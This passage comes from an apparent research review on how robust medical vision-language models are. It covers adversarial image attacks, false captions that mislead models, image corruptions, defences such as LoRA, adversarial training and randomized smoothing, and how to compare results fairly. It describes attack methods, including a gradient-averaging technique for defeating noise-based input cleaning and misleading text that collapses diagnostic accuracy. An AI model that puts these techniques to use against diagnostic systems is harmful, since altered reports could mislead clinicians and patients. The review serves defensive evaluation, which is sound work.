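Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering are inherently more resistant to attack. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, which they class as reasoning models, had lower scores than InternVL and QwenVL.

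Two models are very few for such a claim, and besides reasoning, they differ from the others in developer, size, training data and image encoder. The encoder matters because the success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the target's encoder resembles the CLIP models used to make the images. Answer style could also matter, because a short report contains fewer details that the judge could find changed.

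The ranking also depends on the attack. MedVLM-R1 looks more robust than GPT-5 under MedFocusLeak (0.40 vs. 0.48) but much less robust under FOA-Attack (0.29 vs. 0.07).

A fairer test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained to reason and one trained to answer directly. Pramana and colleagues come close to this with Qwen3-VL 4B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the direct-answer version scored 26.1% under PGD and the reasoning version 25.1%, so reasoning gave no protection.

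They nevertheless conclude that reasoning improves robustness, because the reasoning version did better after both had trained on adversarial images (84.5% compared with 82.3%). With more than 17,000 test questions, a 2-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of questions. But only the reasoning version had gone through a second stage of adversarial training, which could explain the whole difference.

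## What makes a medical vision-language model more robust?

Developers can train a model further, clean each image before the model receives it, or reject images whose quality is too poor. The largest measured gain comes from training on adversarial images, which in one study more than tripled accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than three points. But the researchers who propose a remedy usually also choose how to test it, and an attacker who knows about the remedy may reduce accuracy more than the attack they tested.

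### Fine-tuning with LoRA

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can adjust every entry in W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W is a d × d matrix, then A is d × r and B is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B.

Imam and colleagues used a rank of 16 to turn BiomedCLIP into RobustMedCLIP. In an image encoder of this type, d is 768, so W has 589,824 entries, while A and B together have 24,576. The researchers adapted the three matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers that control how each image patch draws information from the others. They therefore trained 884,736 numbers, about 1% of the encoder's 87 million. However, AB can respond to at most 16 independent patterns in a layer's input.

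They trained these numbers on between 1% and 10% of the clean training images, using the ordinary classification loss, and never showed the model a corrupted image. The results for blood cells were:

| Training images used | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop (points) | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (BiomedCLIP) | 8.6% | 8.3% | 0.3 | – |
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% | 15.1 | 0.4 hours |
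| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% | 34.2 | 0.7 hours |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% | 28.5 | 1.3 hours |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% | 37.3 | 1.6 hours |

With about 120 labelled images (the 1% row), accuracy on corrupted images nearly quadrupled. Adding more clean images after that mostly improved accuracy on clean images. Going from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy by almost 7 points but lowered corrupted accuracy by 2 points.

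RobustMedCLIP was more accurate than BiomedCLIP on corrupted images in eight of the study's ten datasets. It was less accurate on BreastMNIST (65.7% compared with 71.7%) and on the *MedMNIST-C* fundus photographs (14.1% compared with 21.5%), so the method does not reliably improve accuracy on every dataset.

Imam and colleagues hypothesise that the diversity of training images matters more than their number, but this experiment varied only the number. A version built on ResNet never scored above 17% on clean blood cell images. That version started from MedCLIP instead of BiomedCLIP, so the encoder type may not be the reason for the low score.

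### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion about LoRA. They fine-tuned two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways and measured how far the overlap between the predicted and true outlines (IoU) fell on degraded images. The mean drop was 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. The gap widened with severity, and the drop with LoRA grew from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity.

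But the two models behaved quite differently. The clean scores below are averages over the five datasets, and the drops are under general corruptions such as noise and blur.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Clean IoU | Drop in IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedSAM | full | 0.91 | 0.021 |
| MedSAM | LoRA | 0.83 | 0.025 |
| SAM-Med2D | full | 0.90 | 0.019 |
| SAM-Med2D | adapter | 0.88 | 0.029 |
| SAM-Med2D | LoRA | 0.77 | 0.051 |

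Most of LoRA's disadvantage comes from SAM-Med2D. On MedSAM, LoRA lost less performance than full fine-tuning on three of the five datasets (skin, brain MRI and endoscopy). An adapter (a small trainable module inserted into the network) fell between LoRA and full fine-tuning on SAM-Med2D. Cui and colleagues recommend the adapter as a lightweight alternative.

Full fine-tuning still produced more accurate outlines on degraded images for both models on all five datasets, because it started from a higher clean score. But LoRA's low clean scores suggest that it may not have been trained well. The researchers list a single learning rate for segmentation, and LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning does. Poor training could have reduced both LoRA's accuracy and its robustness.

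### How both findings can be true

Imam and colleagues compare LoRA with no fine-tuning, starting from a model that scored below chance on blood cells, whereas Cui and colleagues compare it with full fine-tuning. If an untuned model scored 10% on degraded images, a LoRA-tuned one 45% and a fully tuned one 60%, LoRA would be a large improvement in Imam's comparison and the weaker option in Cui's.

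Imam and colleagues mainly report errors on corrupted images, while Cui and colleagues report the drop in performance from clean images. Their results look more alike when both are measured by this drop. RobustMedCLIP lost 37 points on blood cells, and the two LoRA-tuned MedGemma models lost 43 and 40 points when locating findings.

Neither study shows how much of those losses LoRA caused, because Imam and colleagues report no fully tuned BiomedCLIP and Cui and colleagues report no fully tuned MedGemma for grounding. Their segmentation models also don't process language, so the ranking of methods may not hold for models that do. Fine-tuning with LoRA is probably worthwhile for a hospital with a few hundred labelled images and an inaccurate model, but the hospital should expect the tuned model to perform much worse on poor images than on good ones.

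### Training on corrupted images

A more direct remedy is to corrupt some of the training images and keep their labels, which teaches the model that noise or blur does not change the diagnosis. *MedMNIST-C* reports that this method makes image classifiers more robust. Those classifiers have no language component, but developers could train the image encoder of a vision-language model the same way.

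RobustMedCLIP's results suggest that such training would help most against corruptions like pixelation and impulse noise. After training on clean images, the model scored only 24.1% on blood cells under pixelation and 19.1% under impulse noise, compared with 67.6% under brightness changes and 64.1% under zoom blur.

A model trained on a corruption will probably do better on that corruption, but a hospital also needs it to cope with faults that nobody simulated. Researchers can test for this by leaving a whole family of corruptions out of training. Training on Gaussian blur and testing on motion blur is a weak test, because both remove fine detail. Training on noise and blur and testing on metal streaks in CT would be more demanding.

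Training on many strongly corrupted images can reward answers that have no visual basis. Suppose noise has completely hidden the pneumonia in a training image, but the label is still "pneumonia". The model can lower its loss only by guessing from whatever information remains, such as how common pneumonia is in the training set. Labeling such images "unreadable" would be better, and would also train the model to flag images that are too poor to use.

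### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to attacks. Before each update, the software attacks the current model and then trains it to answer correctly on the altered image. In the notation of Pramana and colleagues, slightly simplified, the goal is:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, s + δ)]

The inner part finds the change δ, within the budget, that most harms the model's answer on input s (an image and a question). The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that harm on average. Because the weights keep changing, the search for δ has to run again for every batch.

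SafeMed-R1 is a training method with two stages. In the first, the model learns to give correct answers on alternating clean and adversarial batches. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and another model gives each one a reward, r, for the quality of its reasoning. Each response gets a score of (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation, and training makes responses with positive scores more likely. The attack in this stage searches for changes that lower the expected reward.

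The reward doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct. The reward model named in the setup, ArmoRM, is a text model, so it presumably can't check the reasoning against the scan either.

| Version of Qwen3-VL 4B | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | clean | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Direct answers | clean and adversarial | 92.8% | 82.3% |
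| Reasoning | clean | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning | clean and adversarial | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 56 percentage points for the direct version and 59 for the reasoning version. Each version also made about 27 more errors per 1,000 questions on clean images, so a hospital that never faced an attack would get less accurate answers without benefiting from the protection. Training took 1,536 hours instead of 1,152 on a cluster of 16 processors. The increase may be larger in other projects, because a five-step attack requires five extra gradient calculations per adversarial batch.

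#### How far to trust the gain

The training attack used five steps and a budget of 0.01. The test attack's budget is unstated. If the test attack was no stronger, the model was tested only against the level of attack it had been trained to resist, and a larger change to the image could still defeat it.

The description of the training attack is also inconsistent. The formulas describe changes to the image, but the list of settings gives the input embeddings as the target. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't correspond to grey levels for embeddings.

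High accuracy under PGD can also be misleading. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker but leave the model vulnerable to harmful changes in the image, so an attack that follows the gradient fails and a different one succeeds. One warning sign is a transfer or query-based attack that does more damage than the white-box attack, since white-box access should never put an attacker at a disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only PGD attacks on images, not attacks tailored to the model's reasoning.

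The SafeMed-R1 evaluation also did not include noise or blur. Earlier work on everyday photographs found that a defence against attacks can help with ordinary corruptions too, so it would be worth testing whether SafeMed-R1's defence does.

#### Prompt tuning

Training the weights takes a lot of compute. For contrastive models, adversarial prompt tuning is an alternative that takes less. It keeps both encoders fixed and trains only a few vectors that replace part of the wording in each label's text. For example, sixteen vectors of 768 numbers would need 12,288 trainable values. The aim is to move the text embeddings so that an attacked image still matches the embedding of its correct label.

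Prompt tuning has a built-in limit when the trained vectors affect only the text, because the attack moves the image embedding and the image encoder is unchanged. If an attacker can move a pneumonia X-ray's embedding to where a healthy X-ray's embedding lies, no wording of the labels can separate the two. Prompt tuning can therefore help against weak attacks that push an image just across a boundary, but probably not against strong ones.

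#### A guarantee from random noise

SafeMed-R1 also includes randomized smoothing, which can guarantee that no small change will alter an answer. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, and all other answers together have probability 1 − p, the result cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

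R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here, the size of the alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, not the largest change to any single pixel.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.32. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image by ε makes a change of size 224ε. The guarantee therefore covers a change of up to 0.32/224, or 0.0014, to every pixel, which is about a third of one grey level. Even the weakest attack on CLIP described earlier, which can change each pixel by up to one grey level, could exceed this limit.

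More noise would extend the guarantee but make the scan harder to read. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each answer may require hundreds of runs of the model. Pramana and colleagues describe the method but report no certified results, and say that scaling it to realistic medical workloads remains an open problem. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a model that called every scan normal would get the largest possible R.

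### Training against misleading text

A visible false caption on a scan can lower a model's accuracy more than a pixel attack. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested models on classification questions whose images carried an incorrect caption, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 6.4%.

The researchers then gave their own 7- and 72-billion-parameter models a second round of training on 17,200 examples of misleading text. All the images came from one collection of bone X-rays that was not used in the test. The table shows classification accuracy before and after this training. Random guessing would score 41.7%.

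| Misleading text | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| False caption on the image | 2.3% | 13.7% | 3.5% | 16.2% |
| False caption in the prompt | 15.0% | 43.8% | 8.2% | 51.0% |
| Wrong label suggested in the prompt | 41.6% | 50.2% | 75.0% | 63.5% |

Training on one type of image also helped with others, such as MRI and ultrasound. It had little effect on the larger model's accuracy, changing its scores on ten standard tests by no more than 2.2 points. However, both models still did far worse than chance when the false caption was on the image.

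Guasch-Martí and colleagues write that the trained models were consistently better under attack, but in the last row, the larger model's accuracy with a wrong suggestion fell from 75.0% to 63.5% after the extra training. Before that training, it had surprisingly done better with a wrong suggestion than with none, perhaps because it used the suggestion to rule out an answer.

Part of the improvement may come from practice with the question format, because accuracy also rose when nothing was misleading. The training used the same kinds of misleading text as the test, so it is unclear whether the models would resist a new kind. The study did not test changes to individual pixels.

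### Cleaning the input

A hospital could process each image to remove harmful changes, without changing the model. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such defences against their own transfer attack, MedFocusLeak, and an earlier one, M-Attack. One defence adds Gaussian noise. The other, ComDefend, uses neural networks to compress and then reconstruct the image, which is meant to remove the adversarial pattern. The scores below are the judge's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how much the reports changed. The defended scores are approximate.

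| Target model | Attack | No defence | With defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwenVL 7B | MedFocusLeak | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| QwenVL 7B | M-Attack | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | MedFocusLeak | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | M-Attack | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their attack remains effective under standard defences. This is fair for QwenVL, where the attack kept about two-thirds of its score, but it lost more than half on BioMedLlama-Vision. For Gemini and GPT-5, they support the claim by saying that their altered images stayed more similar to the originals than M-Attack's did, but this does not show whether the attack still changed the models' reports.

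The defended scores could understate the benefit of cleaning. Noise and compression can change a report without any attack. If the judge compared the report on the cleaned image with one on the untouched original, it would have counted those changes as the attack's success.

#### An attacker who knows about the defence

These scores may also overstate the protection, because the formulas for MedFocusLeak do not take either defence into account. An attacker who knows that the hospital adds noise can calculate the gradient for many noisy copies of the image and follow the average:

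average gradient = (1/K) Σ ∇L(x + δ + η_k)

Here η_k is the k-th random noise pattern and K is the number of copies. The resulting change δ works for most noise patterns, so it will probably work for the one the hospital adds. MedFocusLeak already averages over random crops of the image, so adding noise to that average would take little extra work. Against ComDefend, the attacker could calculate the gradient through the compression networks as well as the target model, or through a substitute for them.

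In the linear model described earlier, random noise alone would be a weak defence, because it barely moves the score and would leave almost all of the attack's effect in place. Real networks are not linear, so noise can disrupt the attack, but it can also disrupt the diagnosis.

Input cleaning could do more harm than the attack if it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, weak noise made BiomedCLIP no better than chance on chest X-rays. A defence that adds noise to every scan would make every patient's result less reliable to protect against a rare event. Any test of input cleaning should therefore report accuracy on unaltered images with the cleaning switched on.

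Cleaning images is more promising for faults that a program can reverse without losing information, such as rotation. Removing noise is riskier because a filter that smooths away grain can also smooth away a small lesion.

### Checking image quality first

A quality gate checks images before diagnosis and sends poor ones back for a repeat scan or on to a doctor. It can be a separate classifier or a vision-language model prompted to assess quality. A separate gate helps because the diagnostic model often fails to flag poor images unprompted.

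The benefit depends on how much accuracy the diagnostic model loses on the images that the gate rejects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are degraded, and the gate rejects 80% of those and 10% of the good ones, or 240 images in total. The table applies this gate to two earlier results: the average multiple-choice accuracy of Liu and colleagues' 40 models (61.5% clean, 55.7% degraded) and MedGemma's accuracy at locating findings (65.4% clean, 22.3% degraded).

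| Task | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 60.3% | 61.2% | 138 | 102 |
| Locating findings | 56.8% | 63.1% | 88 | 152 |

The gate removes more than a third of the errors in locating findings, but on multiple-choice questions it discards more correct answers than wrong ones and raises accuracy by less than a point. Because its benefit can vary this much between tasks, a hospital would have to set the threshold separately for each use.

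Rejecting an image can also harm patients in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. A repeat CT or X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, and a patient at a mobile screening clinic may never come back. Scans of larger patients tend to be noisier, and people who are in pain or confused find it harder to keep still, so a strict quality gate would probably reject these patients' images more often.

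An image-quality check offers little protection against adversarial attacks. An adversarial image can look almost perfect, so a check for noise or blur would normally let it through. If the check is a neural network, an attacker could also target it, for instance to make it reject good scans.

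## Can robustness results from different studies be compared?

Readers usually can't compare the headline figures of two robustness studies directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points of accuracy on degraded images in the VQA test by Cui and colleagues, but only about 2.5 in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. MedGemma lost the least accuracy of the five models in the VQA test, 3.1 points, yet its accuracy fell by 41% on the poor-quality fundus photographs used by Cheng and colleagues. The gap for Gemini probably comes from how the researchers scored its replies, while the gap for MedGemma comes mostly from differences in tasks and measures.

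### The two results for Gemini 2.5 Flash

The 2.5-point loss that Liu and colleagues report for Gemini is an average over the categories of degradation and both severity levels. With all the questions pooled, Gemini lost 0.2 points at the mild level (L1) and 5.4 at the severe one (L2). L2 is the fairest match for the other test, which included strongly degraded images, but the losses in the two tests still differ by about 31 points.

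Two other models took part in both tests, and their results are much closer:

| Model | Loss in Cui's test (points) | Loss at L2 in Liu's test (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| MedGemma | 3.1 | 4.7 |

(The 4.7 is for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. Cui and colleagues don't give the size of theirs.)

The cause of the gap therefore affected Gemini far more than the other models. One possible cause is that the two studies used different versions of Gemini, because a provider can update a model without changing its name and neither paper gives a date for the version it tested. Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet while Cheng and colleagues were testing it, and the two versions flagged motion artefacts at quite different rates. But Gemini's accuracy on clean images was almost the same in both studies, at 67.0% and 67.4%, so a different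 version would have had to perform differently only on degraded images.

Severity can't easily explain the gap either. The SSIM scale goes down to 0.50, where some images may be unreadable, whereas radiologists chose L2 as difficult but still readable. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, a loss of 42 points. If the 36.1-point loss is also a plain average over the five SSIM levels, Gemini would have had to lose 12.5 points at level 1 even if it had guessed at levels 2 to 5. But level 1 images have an SSIM of at least 0.90, and Gemini lost almost nothing at the radiologists' mild level.

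The questions also overlap, since Cui and colleagues drew theirs from OmniMedVQA, one of the three sources Liu and colleagues used. The choice of corruptions doesn't help explain the difference in results, since blur did the most damage in Cui's VQA test, but Gemini lost only 1.0 point on resolution and blur in Liu's.

The remaining possible explanation is how replies were handled. If Gemini's real accuracy on the degraded images was 61.6% (a loss of 5.4 points), and half of its replies contained no usable answer, its score would be 30.8%, almost exactly the published figure. The model might have declined to diagnose from a poor image, or written an explanation that the software couldn't match to an option. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before it answers, so a limit on reply length could have cut it off before it chose an option.

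This is speculation, because the paper defines accuracy as the share of answers that match the correct one but doesn't describe the prompt or how the software extracted answers from replies. A reporting mistake is also possible, because the paper's breakdown by corruption doesn't fit a loss of 36 points. Counting Gemini's replies without a valid option would resolve most of the uncertainty.

#### What a parsing rule can do

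Liu and colleagues, who asked for a single letter, do publish their rule. If the reply is longer, the software takes the first capital letter in it. Taken literally, the rule misreads many ordinary sentences:

| Reply | Letter the rule takes | What a person would understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "C" | C | C |
| "The answer is C" | T | C |
| "Answer: C" | A | C |
| "Because of the noise, I can't tell" | B | no answer |
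| "Cannot determine" | C | no answer |

This rule doesn't lower the score of a model that follows the instruction. A model that adds explanations when an image is poor could lose accuracy without misreading more images, and a refusal would occasionally count as a correct diagnosis. The code may be stricter than the description, for example by accepting only letters that match an option.

### The two results for MedGemma

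The VQA loss of 3.1 is in percentage points, but the 41% loss on fundus photographs is relative. In percentage points, the fundus loss was between 19 and 30, still at least six times the VQA loss.

The tests have little in common besides the model. Cui and colleagues tested it on clean images and then on degraded versions of the same images, while Cheng and colleagues compared two different sets of photographs and counted responses that cited poor image quality as errors. MedGemma gave such responses for 78% of the ungradable photographs. If it also gave them for 20 to 30 of the poor but readable photographs that it would otherwise have classified correctly, this would account for the whole loss.

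Liu's benchmark can't be used to decide between the two results because it has no fundus photographs. Both could be true, since MedGemma may be stable when it chooses among given options and either unreliable or very cautious when it judges poor-quality pictures of the retina.

Cui and colleagues conclude that MedGemma is the most consistently robust medical model, but they compared only three medical models, two of which were versions of MedGemma. MedGemma also lost 43 points when locating findings. A hospital that wants to use MedGemma for eye screening should give more weight to the fundus result, despite the weaker study design, because the task and artefacts are closer to the hospital's own.

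### Absolute, relative and chance-adjusted measures

Cheng and colleagues use the relative drop in accuracy to compare tasks with different clean accuracies. In their example, a model's accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a relative change of −28.6%. But their task has two answers and guessing would score 0.5, so the model has lost all of its measurable ability rather than 28.6% of it.

A chance-adjusted measure takes account of this:

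share retained = (degraded accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

It is 1 if degradation does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. For Gemini's fall from 67.0% to 30.9%, assuming four options, the three measures are:

- absolute drop: 67.0 − 30.9 = 36.1 points
- relative drop: 36.1 / 67.0 = 53.9%
- share retained: (30.9 − 25) / (67.0 − 25) = 5.9 / 42.0 = 14.0%

So a model that "lost about half its accuracy" had lost 86% of its advantage over guessing.

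The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. The next table shows all three measures for four of the models that Liu and colleagues tested at L2, again assuming four options.

| Model | Clean | L2 | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 45.3% | 42.2% | 3.1 | 6.9% | 85% |
| ShowO2 1.5B | 43.2% | 39.4% | 3.8 | 8.8% | 79% |
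| InternVL3 78B | 74.0% | 68.6% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 6.0 | 8.5% | 87% |

Janus-Pro had the smallest absolute drop of all 40 models, but it retained less of its advantage over guessing than GPT-5, which lost almost twice as many points. ShowO2 ranks second in this table by absolute drop but last by the other two measures. Across all 40 models, Gemma 3 27B lost the most points (8.6), while the 7-billion-parameter BAGEL-MoT lost the largest share of its accuracy (17.4%).

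Models with similar relative drops in accuracy can also lose very different shares of their advantage over guessing. Weak artefacts lowered chest X-ray accuracy by 10.5% in the study by Cheng and colleagues, and L2 degradation lowered the average accuracy of Liu's models by 9.4%. But the X-ray models kept about 39% of their advantage over guessing, while Liu's models kept about 84%.

The chance-adjusted share is accurate only if the chance level is right, and Liu's prompt allows for questions with more than four options. If chance were 20% in Cui's test, Gemini would have retained 23% of its advantage over chance instead of 14%, and if it were 30%, only 2%. When clean accuracy is close to chance, the denominator is small, so a few images can change the result greatly. The measure also can't be used for a model that answers every question the same way, because such a model has no advantage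 to retain.

Guessing may also be the wrong floor, since models can often answer from the question alone. If GPT-4o mini could answer 40% of Cui's questions without the image, its fall from 50.0% to 44.0% would mean that it kept only 4 of the 10 points the image had added, which would make it look fragile. The measure would be more informative if researchers replaced the 25% guessing floor with the model's accuracy on blank or mismatched images, tested with the same prompt.

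The best measure depends on the purpose. A hospital mainly needs the accuracy on degraded images, because that determines how many patients get a wrong answer, while someone studying why models fail needs the share of clean-image accuracy that a model retains on those images.

### Refusals

Cheng and colleagues defend counting refusals and complaints about image quality as errors. They argue that such answers contribute little to detecting disease and that other studies of medical AI also count them as errors. They acknowledge that the rule may underestimate models with strong safeguards, since declining to answer can be responsible.

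The rule is reasonable for measuring how much work a model can do without help, but it hides a difference that matters to patients. Here are two imaginary models tested on 100 images:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Accuracy when it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 60% | 86% |

If refusals count as errors, two models can have the same accuracy even though model A gives four times as many wrong diagnoses as model B, which refuses more cases. If poor images made model B refuse 20 more cases out of 100, all of which it had previously got right, it would appear to lose 20 points of robustness, just as if it had misdiagnosed them.

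Leaving refusals out of the calculation creates the opposite problem, because a model could score 100% by answering only the easiest question. The safest practice is to report all three counts for clean and degraded images. Mehmood and colleagues similarly recommend that VQA researchers measure how the error rate changes with the share of questions a model answers, and whether passing uncertain cases to a person helps.

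### How many images a difference represents

For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 67% accuracy on 500 questions, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way. Cui and colleagues write that they extracted 500 samples "among the three tasks", which could mean 500 for each task or 500 in total. If it means 500 in total, split evenly, each task had about 167 samples and the margin would be about 7 points. Both margins are larger than MedGemma's drop in accuracy.

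In the study by Cheng and colleagues, average accuracy on brain MRI fell by 3.34% from 0.645, or about four of the 200 images per model and artefact. The average over several models is steadier than any one result, but every model processed the same 200 scans, so an unusual selection would affect them all.

Benchmark sizes can mislead because they may count degraded copies of the same image. Liu and colleagues compare the earlier study's 6,600 questions with their own 24,894, but the 6,600 come from 600 original images, and about 4,300 of the 24,894 appear to be clean originals. Copies of the same X-ray are not independent, because a model that can't recognise one patient's pneumonia will probably fail on every version. Treating the roughly 10,000 pairs at L2 as independent gives each model a margin of error of about 1 point, while counting only the originals gives 1.5, so differences of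 a few tenths of a point between models mean little.

The original images may not be independent either. Each scan in Cheng's MRI source produced several images, and the X-ray source doesn't give the number of scans per patient. Resampling whole patients instead of images would account for any dependence, but it requires knowing which images came from which patient.

### Comparing the same images in pairs

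Comparing two overall accuracies ignores the fact that each degraded image has a clean twin. McNemar's test uses the pairs and looks only at the images on which the model's result changed. If b images went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A test statistic above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. When the result changed for only a few images, an exact version of the test treats each change as a coin toss. The table shows two ways accuracy could fall by 6 points on 200 images.

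| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Statistic | p-value | 95% margin on the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 2 | 9.0 | 0.003 | ±3.8 points |
| 56 | 44 | 1.4 | 0.23 | ±9.8 points |

In the first row, nearly all the results that changed with the artefact got worse. In the second, half of the results changed, some for the better and some for the worse, and the overall fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A test that treats the clean and degraded images as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.22 in both cases. Reporting b and c, the numbers of results that changed in each direction, would also show that the second model is less dependable.

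If a model gets four fewer images right, the exact p-value is at least 0.125, which is its value when four images are lost and none gained. At least six images must change, all in the same direction, for the p-value to drop below 0.05.

Published accuracies are sometimes enough to show that a change is statistically significant. BiomedCLIP classified about 152 of 200 clean X-rays correctly and 93 of the noisy ones. It made only 48 errors on the clean images, so noise could have corrected at most 48 classifications, in which case it also made 107 correct ones wrong. Even then the test statistic would be 22, so the drop is significant however the results are paired. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain on cropped brain scans is less certain. Its accuracy rose from about 130 correct scans to 148, which gives a p-value between below 0.001 and about 0.1, depending on how many scans changed in each direction.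 Cheng and colleagues published their label for every reply, so anyone could count these changes.

#### The t-tests in the study by Cheng and colleagues

Cheng and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew a new set of 200 images from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the accuracy. They did this 1,000 times, keeping the same balance between normal and diseased images. The spread of the 1,000 accuracies is a good estimate of the uncertainty.

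The researchers then describe dividing the standard deviation of the 1,000 bootstrap values by 5 to get the standard error, but that standard deviation already is the standard error. The division would make every confidence interval five times too narrow. The printed intervals don't seem to have this fault. BiomedCLIP's 77.0% on clean MRI has an interval from 72.0% to 82.0%, which is about the right width for 200 images. The ends of the intervals are also multiples of 1/200, or 1/100 for sensitivity, which suggests that the researchers read them directly from the sorted bootstrap results.

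The p-values are more doubtful, because the article doesn't say which data went into its t-tests. In the main figure, every comparison has a p-value below 0.001 unless labeled otherwise, as one would expect if the tests treated the resamples as independent data. If the 1,000 accuracies for each condition have a standard deviation of 0.03, the test's standard error is 0.03 × √(2/1,000), or 0.0013. A difference of one image, or 0.005 in accuracy, would then have a t-value of 3.7 and a p-value of about 0.0002. With 10,000 resamples of the same images, the t-value would rise to 12.

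A sound bootstrap would resample images at random, keep each image's clean and degraded results together, and calculate the difference in accuracy for each resample. The middle 95% of those differences is the 95% confidence interval, and more resamples only reduce the random variation in its endpoints.

The study also includes 90 comparisons for one prompt, covering six models, three imaging types and five artefacts. At a threshold of 0.05, four or five of them would look significant even if no artefact had any effect. Until somebody reruns the analysis with paired tests, the large drops in this study are credible, but the small drops and most of the gains are only suggestive.

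### What has to match before two attacks are comparable

An attack study measures the attack as well as the model. Five features have to match: the attacker's access, the perturbation budget, the number of steps or queries, the definition of success, and the model's errors on clean images. The published tests differ on nearly all of them:

| Study | Access | Budget | Main result | Clean accuracy |
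| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Self-Calibrated Consistency* | white-box | 1/255 | accuracy under attack | 61.5% for CLIP |
| Pramana and colleagues | described as white-box | unstated in the setup | accuracy under attack | 68.8% for MedGemma |
| Query-based study of MedGemma and Qwen | next-token scores | not in the abstract | share of correct answers overturned | not in the abstract |
| Ghosh and colleagues | other models' weights | 16/255 | a judge's rating of changes in reports | not applicable |

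Studies need to report the pixel scale of an attack budget, as the factor-of-two differences described earlier show, and how they measure the size of a change. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 is tiny if the limit applies to each pixel separately, but it has a size of 1.5 if size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is the largest possible change on the first measure but has a size of only 1.0 on the second, so the two measures rank these attacks in opposite orders.

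An attacker who keeps the best result never does worse with more steps or queries. A model that withstands five steps of PGD may fail after 100, so its score after five steps can't be compared with the score of a model attacked for 100. For query-based attacks, a curve of how many answers have changed after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would be much more useful than one success rate.

Studies also need to report accuracy on clean images. If an attack overturns the same share of correct answers in two models, the one with lower clean accuracy will usually score lower under attack and wrongly appear less robust.

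Matching all five features doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because models have different weaknesses. The ranking of MedVLM-R1 and GPT-5 reversed when Ghosh and colleagues switched attacks. A sound comparison would run several attacks on every model and count an image as safe only if none of them succeeds.

### What reporting standards ask for

In their 2026 review, Mehmood and colleagues write that robustness tests are essential for real-world use but that researchers run them only occasionally. They want tests on data from new hospitals, new devices and later years, on noisy and compressed images, and on reworded text. Their audit of 13 studies can't show how rare such tests are, because it covers language scores, expert evaluation and speed but not robustness.

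The review proposes that studies making claims about clinical performance should at least report confidence intervals, results for each finding, an analysis of how serious the errors are, and stress tests suited to the intended use. It recommends that tables comparing models include the dataset version, the split by patient, the preprocessing, the image resolution and the evaluation code. It also warns against ranking results from different protocols.

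These requirements would have prevented several of the problems above, but two studies could meet the robustness requirement and still be impossible to compare, because it doesn't specify which corruptions to use, how to set their severity, how to score a refusal or what budget to give an attacker. The review treats CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI, guidelines for reporting medical-imaging AI and prediction models, as complements to its own list, and notes that following a reporting guideline isn't authorisation for clinical use.

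### The main corruption studies side by side

| Study | Original test material | Harshest images used for accuracy | Prompt | Reply without a valid answer | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
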